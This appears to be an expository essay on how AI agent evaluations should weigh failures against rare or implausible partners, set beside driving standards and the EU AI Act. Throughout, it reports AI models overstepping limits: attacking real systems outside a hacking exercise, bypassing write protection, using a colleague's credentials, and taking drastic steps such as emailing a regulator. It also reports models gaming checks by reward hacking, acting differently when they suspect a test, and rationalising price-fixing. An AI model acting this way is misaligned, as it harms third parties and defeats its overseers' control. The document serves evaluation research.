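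Namkoong and colleagues have the evaluator choose the worst acceptable result and calculate the smallest shift in the mix that would produce it, rather than choose how far the mix may shift. They argue that people find it easier to name a tolerable loss than a plausible KL divergence. If the company can tolerate lies in 5% of negotiations, the smallest shift that reaches this limit has a divergence of about 0.22, which few managers could interpret. But the shifted mix has roughly 4% threateners and 3% self-saboteurs, and a manager can judge whether that is realistic. If only the threateners become more common, their share has to reach about 14% to produce the same rate of lies.

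A curve can also show which agent is better when people disagree about θ. The second purchasing agent lies to every supplier 3% of the time, so it scores 3% at any θ. The first agent does better whenever θ is above about 0.11, so the company doesn't have to choose between 0.2 and 1. Equivalently, the first agent tells fewer lies unless threateners make up more than about 7% of suppliers.

A curve still depends on the pool, the estimated shares and the result plotted. If the company plots losses instead of lies, the second agent does better even with full trust in the estimated shares, costing the company $4.46 per negotiation compared with $15.70 for the first.

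## What does a failure against an implausible partner show about the agent?

The purchasing agent lies to the self-saboteur in four episodes out of five, but only one supplier in 10,000 behaves like that. An evaluator could dismiss those lies as a reaction to something that will almost never happen, or could argue that the strange supplier has exposed a lasting weakness. That argument has three premises:

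1. The agent did something wrong that it could have avoided.
2. The cause lies in the agent, not in the oddness of the partner or the test.
3. The same cause can operate when the partner is ordinary.

Some of the premises can be true when others are false. A cook who can't finish a dish because a saboteur is blocking the plates has done nothing wrong. KataGo lost to the ring attack because of a fault of its own, and it could have defended against the attack, but ordinary players almost never triggered that fault. All three premises hold for the cook who assumes that everyone moves clockwise, since plenty of people go the other way.

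### Could the agent have avoided it?

For payoff failures, regret answers this question, which is why a missed deal with the self-saboteur doesn't count against the agent. The same calculation works for lies:

regret in lies = the agent's lie rate − the lowest lie rate any policy could achieve with that supplier

An honest policy is available with every supplier, so the second term is always zero and the regret is the full 80%. Under the filter, the missed deal doesn't count against the agent, but all of the lies do, because a self-saboteur that can block a deal still can't make the agent invent a rival offer.

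Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a test with the same structure. A model has to retrieve a secret file in a hacking exercise, but it can reach the file only by going through systems outside the exercise. A model that respects the limits can't succeed, so it shouldn't lose marks for failing to find the file, but it can still avoid attacking the outside systems. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%.

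Avoidability is harder to judge on the road, where a program that generates reckless drivers can easily cause a crash that nobody could have escaped. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) count a crash against the automated car only if a careful and competent driver would have avoided it in the same situation. This standard comes from a UN regulation, and computer models represent the careful driver. They trained a program to steer nearby cars into crashes that meet the standard, then checked the crashes with three driver models that differ mainly in how they react and brake.

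| Who would have avoided the crash? | Share of crashes |
|---|---|
| Main model, which brakes gradually | 88.7% |
| Japanese model | 79.7% |
| Model based on safe distances | 97.1% |
| All three | 73.8% |
| At least one | 97.8% |

For about a quarter of the crashes, whether a careful driver would have avoided them depends on how that driver is modeled. The answer also depends on the road. At German roundabouts, the main model would have avoided only 57.5% of the crashes. Xiao and colleagues explain that the model can only brake, which gives it fewer ways to avoid cars approaching from the side, so a person who steered away might have avoided more of the crashes.

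An avoidable crash can still involve an implausible partner. When Xiao and colleagues gave their program a simpler way of choosing its moves, three quarters of the crashes that the main model would have avoided involved physically infeasible driving by the other car. With the full version, the figure was under 3%.

Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, use a rougher rule. They call a crash avoidable if, at any moment they sampled in the last two seconds, the tested car had at least five metres of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance, in metres:

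v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5

Here v is the car's speed in metres per second, 6.5 is an assumed braking rate and 1.5 is a safety margin. By this rule, 39.8% of the crashes were avoidable in one set-up and 80.3% in another with a different policy for the tested car's speed. Ghazal and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves and call the result weak evidence that a crash reveals a correctable fault.

With the two-second window, driving too fast can also make an avoidable crash count as unavoidable. Suppose a car heads for a stationary obstacle without braking and has no room to swerve. At 20 metres per second, it is 40 metres away when the window opens and needs about 32 metres to stop, so the crash counts as avoidable. At 30 metres per second, it is 60 metres away and needs about 71 metres, so the crash counts as unavoidable, even though the car could have stopped if it had braked a second earlier.

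A negotiation can have the same problem. When a hard bargainer walks out, it may already be too late to save the deal, but the agent's opening offer may have caused the walkout. An evaluator who looks only at the last few messages would miss this. Lies are easier to judge, because the agent can tell the truth in any message, however badly the negotiation has gone.

### When the partner looks like a test

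The agent may also suspect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. After the supplier refuses forty profitable offers, the purchasing agent could reasonably conclude that the supplier isn't real. It might then behave better because someone is probably watching, which would hide failures. Or it might behave worse because a lie would harm nobody, which would produce failures that might not occur with a partner it believes is real.

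Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish a model's suspicion of being tested that is caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. A task can be so unusual that a model would suspect a test even in real use. If the test uses the same kinds of tasks as deployment, this suspicion does little harm to the evaluation, because it will arise in both. Suspicion caused by the environment, such as by tool results that look fake, may arise only in the test.

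A self-sabotaging supplier's refusals would look just as suspicious if the supplier were real. If the agent lies because of the refusals, it will probably lie to both real and simulated suppliers of this kind. But if it lies because the simulated supplier sends identical replies within a millisecond, it may not lie to a real one. Either way, we can't infer much from the lies about how the agent would treat friendly hagglers, who give it no reason to doubt that they are real.

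Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, placed four models in the role of research assistant at an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. They found no sabotage. But when the models could reason before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. The researchers warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody would catch it.

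Counting how often a model mentions being in a test can understate its awareness. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, studied automated audits, in which one language model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's actions. GPT-5.5 hardly ever mentioned being in a test. But when the researchers showed it an audit next to a real conversation and asked which was more realistic, it chose the audit only 1% of the time, compared with about half the time for a model that couldn't tell them apart.

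To make the audits more realistic, Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor draft four versions of each move. Over two rounds, a copy of the tested model criticised each draft and the auditor revised it. The copy then picked the version that looked most like real use.

| Tested model | Audit judged more realistic, before | After | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
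| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

More realistic audits reduced misbehaviour only in GPT-5.5, which suggests that the other models had not misbehaved mainly because the audits seemed artificial. Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour had involved drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, in scenarios that combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody to turn to. The realistic audits never produced this combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead. Its earlier failures therefore depended on an unusual situation, though one that a real whistleblower might face.

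Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed in the opposite direction. In the original audits, the auditor stated the harm openly, and the model refused to take part. When the auditor hid the same harm inside routine work, the model often went along, even after noting the problem in its reasoning. Testing it only with partners who were open about the harm would have made it look safer than it was.

The comparison is imperfect because the realistic audits strayed further from the situations they were supposed to test, but GPT-5.5's improvement persisted in the audits that stayed on topic. Ahlqvist and colleagues also used about the same amount of computing power for longer audits with several attempts. The worst of those attempts contained more concerning behaviour than the realistic audits but were much less realistic. An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between finding more failures and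 finding failures that are easier to interpret.

### Failures that depend on the auditor

The auditor's instructions can also change the result. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) measured reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. The study tested four pairings of an auditor and a tested model. Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration cut the average score on a ten-point scale from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairings already scored close to the minimum.

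Giving the auditor records of how the tested model had behaved on a related benchmark raised the scores in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Much of this increase appeared even when the auditor saw only the abstract of the benchmark's paper. The abstract may have given the auditor better ideas for provoking the behaviour.

A high score may partly reflect a skilful auditor, and a low score is also ambiguous. The codebase made the audits in those two pairings more realistic, but it may also have limited the auditor to a setting with fewer chances to cheat. If a more realistic supplier never asks the purchasing agent about rival offers, the agent will tell fewer lies about them without being any more honest.

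Starting an audit from a real conversation can reduce the auditor's influence. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut real coding sessions short and had an auditor continue each for up to three exchanges. They ran 900 audits, 100 for each combination of three models and three situations. In one situation, the model's own login fails while a colleague's login details are in a nearby file.

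Lim and Neo used instructions from Gram, a 2026 auditing framework by Lindner and colleagues that tells the auditor to observe the model instead of trying to provoke it. These instructions weren't enough to make invented scenarios convincing. A judge comparing such audits with real sessions picked the audit as more realistic 29% of the time. The figure was 42% for audits that continued a real session and 43% for the real sessions themselves.

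The models still overstepped, at rates from 1% to 94% depending mostly on the situation. Most cases were mild or involved no overstepping, and about seven in ten received the lowest severity score. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 kept getting around a file's write protection after a written rule forbade it, while the other two models stopped. A model voiced doubt about whether the situation was real in only five of the 900 audits, and none said outright that it was in a test.

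These results show that models can misbehave with partners who give them little reason for suspicion, but not that any particular failure with a strange partner would also happen with an ordinary one. To test this, an evaluator has to change how real or ordinary the partner seems while keeping the opportunity for the failure fixed.

### Targets that were real

UK AISI made such a comparison after a serious incident in its own tests. In July 2026, it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the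 project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The model had called its targets "personas", so it might have attacked because it believed the targets were part of the exercise. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident from just before the attack. In long tasks, a summary periodically replaces the full record of what the model has done. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the results of its actions, so nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an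 attack would harm anyone.

After about four edits that added information about the victim, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. It still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. Attacks fell to 3 in 25 runs only when a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK" was also added.

The model's reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated were also poor. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but people who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. In many runs the models didn't consider whether the maintainer was real at all. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

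Six of the seven models in the experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it may not be safer. The researchers think it may have behaved well partly because it more often suspected a test of its alignment. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often.

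Mythos 5 may also have noticed that the replay was simulated, whatever was in its summary, and the researchers can't rule this out. The original attack doesn't have this problem because the maintainer really existed, but nobody can be sure what the model believed during that attack.

Four separate incidents at Anthropic raise the same issue as UK AISI's. In each, a Claude model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's live database.

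In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called their surroundings a simulation. By September, it concluded that it shouldn't have relied on those statements. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of output from the PyPI incident on its own, judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. But during the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model read the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

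Like UK AISI, Anthropic reran parts of the incident with altered evidence. The researchers added stronger signs that the system was real at the point where the model was about to commit to uploading the package. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went beyond the exercise stayed at about 45%. When the researchers then added a line stating that the server was a live host on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued the upload by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it.

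A clear statement worked in Anthropic's rerun, while 16 pieces of information failed in UK AISI's, possibly because of where the information appeared. Anthropic's statement came immediately before the model's next action, but UK AISI's edits were part of a long summary. Anthropic found a similar effect when it reminded the model which systems belonged to the exercise. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since reading it.

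Similar attacks can also have different causes. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often. An evaluator who saw only that both models had broken into real systems might have tried the same fix for both.

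These incidents undermine the excuse that a model failed only because its partner seemed unreal, since real partners can seem unreal too. A model that harms anyone it takes for a simulation is dangerous to those partners. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model states in its reasoning that it is in a simulation.

The incidents are weaker evidence about everyday work. The software maintainer was an ordinary person, but the model was doing a hacking exercise, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack. Still, Anthropic reports a milder case from a business simulation, in which Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical, then found reasons to join in. If both cases show the same tendency to explain away objections, that tendency can appear outside hacking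 exercises.

### Making the partner more ordinary

The company can test whether the purchasing agent lies to the self-saboteur for a reason that also applies to ordinary suppliers by making the self-saboteur more ordinary one step at a time. Suppose the agent might be lying either because it thinks it is about to lose a deal or because it thinks the supplier is fake. The table shows the lie rates the company might see under each explanation (the numbers are invented).

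| Supplier | If the agent lies when a deal seems lost | If the agent lies when the supplier seems fake |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses every offer without explanation | 80% | 80% |
| Refuses every offer but gives believable reasons | 78% | 8% |
| Gives reasons and accepts a fair offer after ten refusals | 45% | 4% |
| Gives reasons and accepts a fair offer after three refusals | 12% | 3% |
| Hard bargainer from the original test | 2% | 2% |

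The first and last rows are the same for both explanations, so the company's original test can't distinguish them. The second row can, because it changes how real the supplier seems without making a deal any more likely. Twenty episodes would be enough to distinguish 78% from 8%, but reliably distinguishing 12% from 3% would take about 130 episodes with each of the two suppliers.

The answer could change the forecast of how often the agent will lie in real negotiations. Suppose 3% of real suppliers refuse ten times before they accept a fair offer, but the hard bargainer in the original test gives in sooner. If the agent lies when a deal seems lost, it will lie to 45% of these suppliers, which raises the overall lie rate from about 1.1% to 2.5%. The test with the self-saboteur would then have revealed a problem that mostly affects negotiations with other suppliers. If the agent lies only when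 the supplier seems fake, the rate hardly changes.

The company should also test the reverse case, a supplier that accepts fair offers but writes like a badly programmed bot. If the agent often lies to this supplier, refusals can't fully explain the lying. In every version, the supplier should ask about rival offers at the same point, so that the agent always has the same opportunity to lie.

Each test should start from the first message. The UK AISI and Anthropic replays started partway through, after the model had done much of the work leading up to the attack, and Anthropic warns that some of the misbehaviour in its replays may simply have continued what came before. If the purchasing agent has already invented a rival offer, it may repeat the lie to an ordinary supplier to stay consistent.

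The company could also train the agent to stop lying to the self-saboteur and then test whether it lies less to hard bargainers, without training it on them. If it does, the two kinds of lie probably share a cause. If it doesn't, the causes may be separate, or the agent may have learned only to recognise the self-saboteur, much as KataGo learned to defend against particular versions of the ring attack. Anthropic reports an encouraging result of this kind, in which adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test excluded from that training.

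If the agent stops lying at some step, the supplier in the step before is the most ordinary one tested that still makes it lie. Suppose the agent lies after ten refusals but not after three. The company can then test the numbers in between to find where the lying starts, and search its records for suppliers who refused that many times. This is much easier than estimating how many suppliers would refuse forever.

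## How should such failures count in a safety claim?

Suppose the purchasing company wants to tell its board, "Fewer than 2% of negotiations contain a lie." This is a safety claim, which is a conclusion about an agent's risk stated together with the conditions under which it should hold. The agent lied to the self-saboteur in 160 of 200 test episodes, and the company has to decide whether those lies count against the claim. It could weight them by how often they will happen and how much harm they do, or ignore them because nobody would expect such a supplier. It could also count them in full because somebody could provoke them on purpose, or report them separately and give them no weight.

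### Frequency and severity

Engineers and lawmakers often define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act does so, as does ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles. Counting failures this way directs repairs to where they prevent the most harm. In a million negotiations, the company expects 11,450 lies, only 80 of them to self-saboteurs. The estimated lie rate is about 1.1% with or without those 80, so the claim still holds.

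The common suppliers cast far more doubt on the claim. With only 200 friendly-haggler episodes, the true overall rate could still be 2.9%, so the test doesn't establish the claim. Suppose 1,000 episodes with friendly hagglers alone produced five lies. The true rate with them would then probably be no higher than 1.2%. If the measured rates for the other suppliers are right, the overall rate would then be below about 1.7%.

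Severity can change which lies matter. The 80 lies to self-saboteurs would cause more than half of the expected harm if each did more than about 142 times as much harm as the average of the other 11,370. At the costs assumed earlier, including $10,000 for a lie to a threatener, each lie to a self-saboteur would have to cost about $196,000. A supplier who never signs anything will rarely have a claim that large, but if a few of these suppliers were really investigators from a competition authority, a fine could easily exceed it.

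In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) object to reducing safety to a total of this kind. They would treat safety as a set of constraints, with low overall risk as only one of them. They imagine automated cars that halve road deaths but double pedestrian deaths, which some people would find unacceptable. They also argue that a consequence can be bad enough to outweigh its low probability.

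They also worry about a heavy tail, meaning many hazards that are each very rare. The self-saboteur adds only 0.008 percentage points to the lie rate. But about 110 different kinds of supplier, each as rare as the self-saboteur and lied to as often, would together push the rate above 2%, even though a company that considered them one at a time could dismiss each one.

Someone who prefers to count by frequency and severity can accept much of this. The company can add up the rare types before dismissing them, and it can set a maximum lie rate for each type of supplier as well as for the average. But the maximum for each type is a constraint of the kind Koopman and Widen want, so the safety claim would no longer rest on frequency and severity alone. The company also can't add up types that nobody has thought of.

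### Partners a developer could have foreseen

Nobody can test every possible supplier, so a developer could reasonably ask to be held responsible only for failures with suppliers it could have foreseen. Drivers also limit what they prepare for. In slides about a draft standard for automated driving, the engineering association IEEE (2022) asks whether a driver plans for the hardest braking theoretically possible from the car in front, or for the braking that experience suggests. A car programmed to assume that every pedestrian will jump into the road could hardly drive through a town.

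The slides define "reasonably foreseeable" as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence" but give no minimum rate. A company with records of 1,000 negotiations has probably never met a self-saboteur, while one with records of a million has met about 100. The same kind of supplier could therefore count as reasonably foreseeable for a large buyer but not for a small one.

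Leaving out the self-saboteur hardly affects the 2% claim. Leaving out the threatener lowers the estimated rate only slightly, from 1.15% to 1.0%, but it cuts the expected loss from $15.70 to about $1 per negotiation. A developer that reports losses therefore has a strong incentive to call threateners implausible.

The main weakness of this approach is that the developer decides which partners are foreseeable. The developer can address this by publishing its list of partners before the tests and letting outsiders check it. It also needs a policy for partners that a search finds later. Finding a strange supplier in a simulation doesn't show that one exists, but the developer can no longer say that nobody had thought of it.

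### Failures an adversary could cause

A stricter company would count any failure that an adversary could bring about, however rare it is now, because people who profit from a weakness can make it common, as KataGo's attackers did. The self-saboteur matters on this view, since any supplier can refuse every offer without skill, money or inside knowledge. An adversary would need to take part in only about 1.1% of the company's negotiations to push the overall lie rate above 2%. That is roughly 11,000 in a million, which one automated supplier could manage.

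An adversary with unlimited time and computing power could probably make any current agent fail at something. A standard that counts any failure as disproof of a safety claim therefore probably can't separate careful developers from careless ones. It also treats an attack that costs millions the same as one that costs nothing.

The company can avoid this by stating what the adversary can do. It might claim that a supplier who hasn't seen the agent's instructions and sends at most 50 messages can't make the agent lie more than 2% of the time. An evaluator can test that claim, and the self-saboteur refutes it if its refusals fit within 50 messages. UL 4600, a safety standard for automated vehicles, is a partial precedent. Its scope, as published by ANSI, the US standards institute, includes physical attacks as well as reasonably foreseeable misuse and abuse.

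### A separate list

The company could also report a rate of 1.14% for the other four types and add a line underneath: "160 lies in 200 episodes with a supplier that refuses every offer." It would then not have to invent a share for a supplier it has never met, and readers with their own estimate of that share could apply it.

Williams and colleagues divide the work of testing in a similar way, since they still consider deliberately difficult tests crucial for rare risks. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) is a closer parallel. Its example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, includes a table of defeaters, doubts that could undermine the argument. One is that an AI might use strategies unlike any human's, so that comparing it with people understates the risk. Some of the doubts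 are still open, and according to the paper, readers should not treat a doubt's presence in the table as evidence that the case will fail.

But the company must eventually decide whether to release the agent. If it would do so whatever failures were listed, those failures have zero weight in practice.

One remedy is to state how common each listed partner would have to become to make the claim false. For self-saboteurs, that is about 1.1% of negotiations, or 110 times their estimated share. For threateners, it is about 3.4%, only seven times their estimated share, so the company should worry about them first. It can count both after the release and suspend the agent if either approaches its threshold. This approach requires the company to estimate only the lie rates and the mix of its other suppliers.

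### Four kinds of claim

The right choice among these approaches depends largely on what the company is claiming. The table uses the measured lie rates as if they were exact and keeps the relative shares of the suppliers not mentioned the same.

| Kind of claim | Example | Effect of the lies to the self-saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Fewer than 2% of negotiations contain a lie. | They add 0.008 points to a rate of about 1.1%, so the claim stands. |
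| Bound under stated conditions | Fewer than 2% contain a lie as long as threateners are at most 3% of suppliers and self-saboteurs at most 0.1%. | They help to set the limits. The rate is 1.94% at these limits, but 2.02% if self-saboteurs reach 0.2%. |
| Resistance to attack | No supplier can make the agent lie in more than 2% of its negotiations with that supplier. | They refute the claim. |
| Disposition | The agent does not lie to win a deal. | They count against the claim, and how strongly depends on why the agent lied. |

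When a safety claim states a rate, the company should weight each co-player by how often the agent would meet it. If the company gave the self-saboteur extra weight because its lies are shocking, the result would no longer estimate how many negotiations contain a lie. A company that cares about severity should make a separate claim about losses.

The bound is more useful than the rate if the mix of suppliers might change. To calculate the bound, the company has to test exotic suppliers, even though they are too rare to affect the present rate. Unlike the penalised worst cases considered earlier, the bound consists of limits that a manager can check against the company's records.

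A disposition is what the agent tends to do in certain circumstances, whether or not they arise. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. So the company can't point to the self-saboteur's rarity to defend the claim that the agent doesn't lie to win a deal. But the test doesn't show why the agent lied. If it lies whenever a deal seems lost, the claim is false. If it lies only to suppliers it thinks are fake, the company would need other evidence about deals, such as the agent's lies to the hard bargainer.

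People easily mistake one kind of claim for another. A board that reads "fewer than 2%" may conclude that the agent is basically honest, or that a hostile supplier couldn't make it lie, but the rate supports neither conclusion.

### How driving standards fix the conditions

Developers of automated cars face the same problem with other road users, and the standard IEEE 2846-2022 requires them to state their assumptions (IEEE, 2022). For a set of common driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a developer has to consider. When a car follows another vehicle, for example, the developer assumes some limit on how hard that vehicle can brake. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the assumptions include a maximum walking or running speed.

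A small calculation shows what is at stake (the speeds and braking rates are invented). Two cars travel at 20 metres per second. The automated car behind takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If b is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front, the gap it needs, in metres, is

20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 7) − 20²/(2 × b)

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. With b at 8 m/s², the gap is 13.6 metres, and at 10 m/s² it is 18.6 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, the rear car would need 38.6 metres. If a developer chooses 8 m/s² and the rear car keeps a gap of 13.6 metres, the cars will crash if the front car brakes at 10 m/s². Whether the crash counts against a claim about foreseeable behaviour depends on where the limit on b lies.

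The slides show these limits as symbols, without numbers. IEEE (2025) later published a recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024, on how to choose the values, update them as a situation develops and check them. Sometimes a regulator sets the value. For example, German rules allow a developer to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². The slides, from early 2022, list only two such assumptions in regulation, including this one.

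It is harder to choose values for pedestrians. In the studies the slides list, their maximum speeds range from 1.8 metres per second for walking to 12.4 for running, which is about the top speed of the fastest sprinter ever measured. Cars would have to drive very slowly past pavements if the assumed limit were that high, but a limit based on walking would leave out a child running after a ball.

The list of foreseeable behaviour also grows. The standard's 2025 amendment, IEEE 2846a, adds scenarios with lane changes and more types of road user. IEEE (2026) reports that the amendment was published in May 2026.

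This covers only part of a car's safety. The standard sets no pass mark for individual scenarios and leaves out errors in perceiving other road users or predicting their movements. IEEE states that the standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. Regulators ask for more. A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The proposal for one of them, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), requires a safety case, virtual, track and real-road testing, and monitoring after release.

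The purchasing company could use the same method and state, before testing, that it assumes suppliers will refuse at most ten fair offers and make at most two threats per negotiation. Everyone could then see that the self-saboteur falls outside the claim and argue about whether ten is the right number. This list of assumptions would protect the company less than it protects a carmaker, because a few measurements can describe much of what a car does, but not what a supplier might write in an email.

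### What EU law treats as foreseeable

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to manage risks throughout a system's life. Under *Article 9*, they must identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of normal use and evaluate risks that may emerge under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that could come about because people behave, or other systems (AI or not) interact with the product, in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. *Recital 65*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to "readily predictable human behaviour".

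None of these passages sets a probability below which a risk stops being foreseeable. The *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), from the law firm White & Case, includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse" among the core concepts that the Act either leaves undefined or defines in a way that raises as many questions as it answers.

A purchasing agent for office supplies would probably not count as high-risk under the Act, but the Act's terms still help classify the example. Negotiating with a stubborn supplier is part of the agent's intended purpose, so the lies to the self-saboteur are a risk of normal use. Article 9 covers both known and foreseeable risks of normal use, so on a natural reading, a company that has recorded 160 lies can't leave them out as unforeseeable. The Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and the company could still argue that it is.

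A supplier who provokes lies in order to sue seems closer to misuse. Attempts to gain an advantage over a negotiator are highly predictable. But it isn't clear that the other party to a negotiation "uses" the agent in the Act's sense.

Article 9 also limits these duties to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information, much as the evaluators discussed earlier count only avoidable failures. It requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so a provider would have to choose its 2% threshold before testing. But it doesn't specify a mix of partners. The agent fails with equal weights and passes with deployment weights, so a provider that fixed only the threshold beforehand could still determine the result by choosing the weights after testing.

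These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for many stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review. For developers of the most capable general-purpose models, the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) extends risk assessment to other software that someone may foreseeably build the model into. That doesn't obviously include a supplier's negotiating program, since it only exchanges messages with the agent.

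### Exclusions in a safety case

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, quote a long-standing definition under which a safety case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A developer may therefore leave out some environments. But they insist that the case should rest on a risk assessment that continues from early development until the system is retired. Otherwise it can become "paper safety", a document that merely approves what the developer has already decided. Under a continuing assessment, the purchasing company would reconsider every excluded supplier whenever new records come in.

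Koopman and Widen would go further and remove the "given environment" from the definition. A car can drive into conditions its developer excluded, such as a sudden downpour, and may have no human driver to notice. They argue that the car must detect that it has left its intended conditions and respond safely.

The purchasing agent could do the same by handing a negotiation over to a person after ten refusals. The company could then leave longer negotiations out of its claim, because the agent would no longer conduct them. Lies told before the tenth refusal would still count. An exclusion that the agent enforces is much stronger than one that is only written in the claim, because it holds even if the company has misjudged how common such suppliers are.

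*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on whether they justify and document the risks they exclude. One framework scored 10% on this criterion. Its developer had promised to consider speculative risks but left out loss of control and automated AI research without giving a reason.

### Leaving out inconvenient partners

A developer that decides which partners are plausible can exclude the ones its agent handles badly. Koopman and Widen describe a crash in which another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but struck them too. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over, dragging the person underneath. The company tried to present this as a freak event that nobody could have foreseen. The first collision may have been unforeseeable, but Koopman and Widen object that the car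 then moved off without establishing where the injured person was, which was a mistake regardless of how the pedestrian came to be there.

They also expect companies that care mainly about compliance to read a standard's definitions in whatever way costs least. Even an honest developer could do this when facing a fixed release date, because "implausible" is vague enough to justify discounting a failure that would delay the release.

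One safeguard is to fix the pool, the weights, the definition of a lie and the threshold before testing. Williams and colleagues did something similar when they forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour. They wrote down three hypotheses in advance and reported that the results didn't support the first. But their frozen forecasts included a change they made to the method after the model's release, though before they looked at the outcomes.

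Fixing the weights early stops a developer from adjusting them to suit the results. It doesn't stop a developer who already suspects that its agent lies to co-players who make threats from leaving those co-players out. Somebody other than the developer has to check the list of co-players to catch that.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind had assumed that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The reviewers pointed to the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024 without any stealth. They recommend that reviewers work out for themselves how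 harm could happen and compare their answers with the developer's.

A reviewer of the purchasing agent could likewise write a list of suppliers before seeing the company's list. But reviewers depend on what the developer gives them. DeepMind's reviewers could assess its argument only because DeepMind had published it, and they couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

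Industry committees are a weaker check. The eight active voting members of the IEEE group behind the driving standards are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia. No voting member represents pedestrians, and regulators attend only occasionally, as observers. This doesn't show that the assumptions are too lenient.

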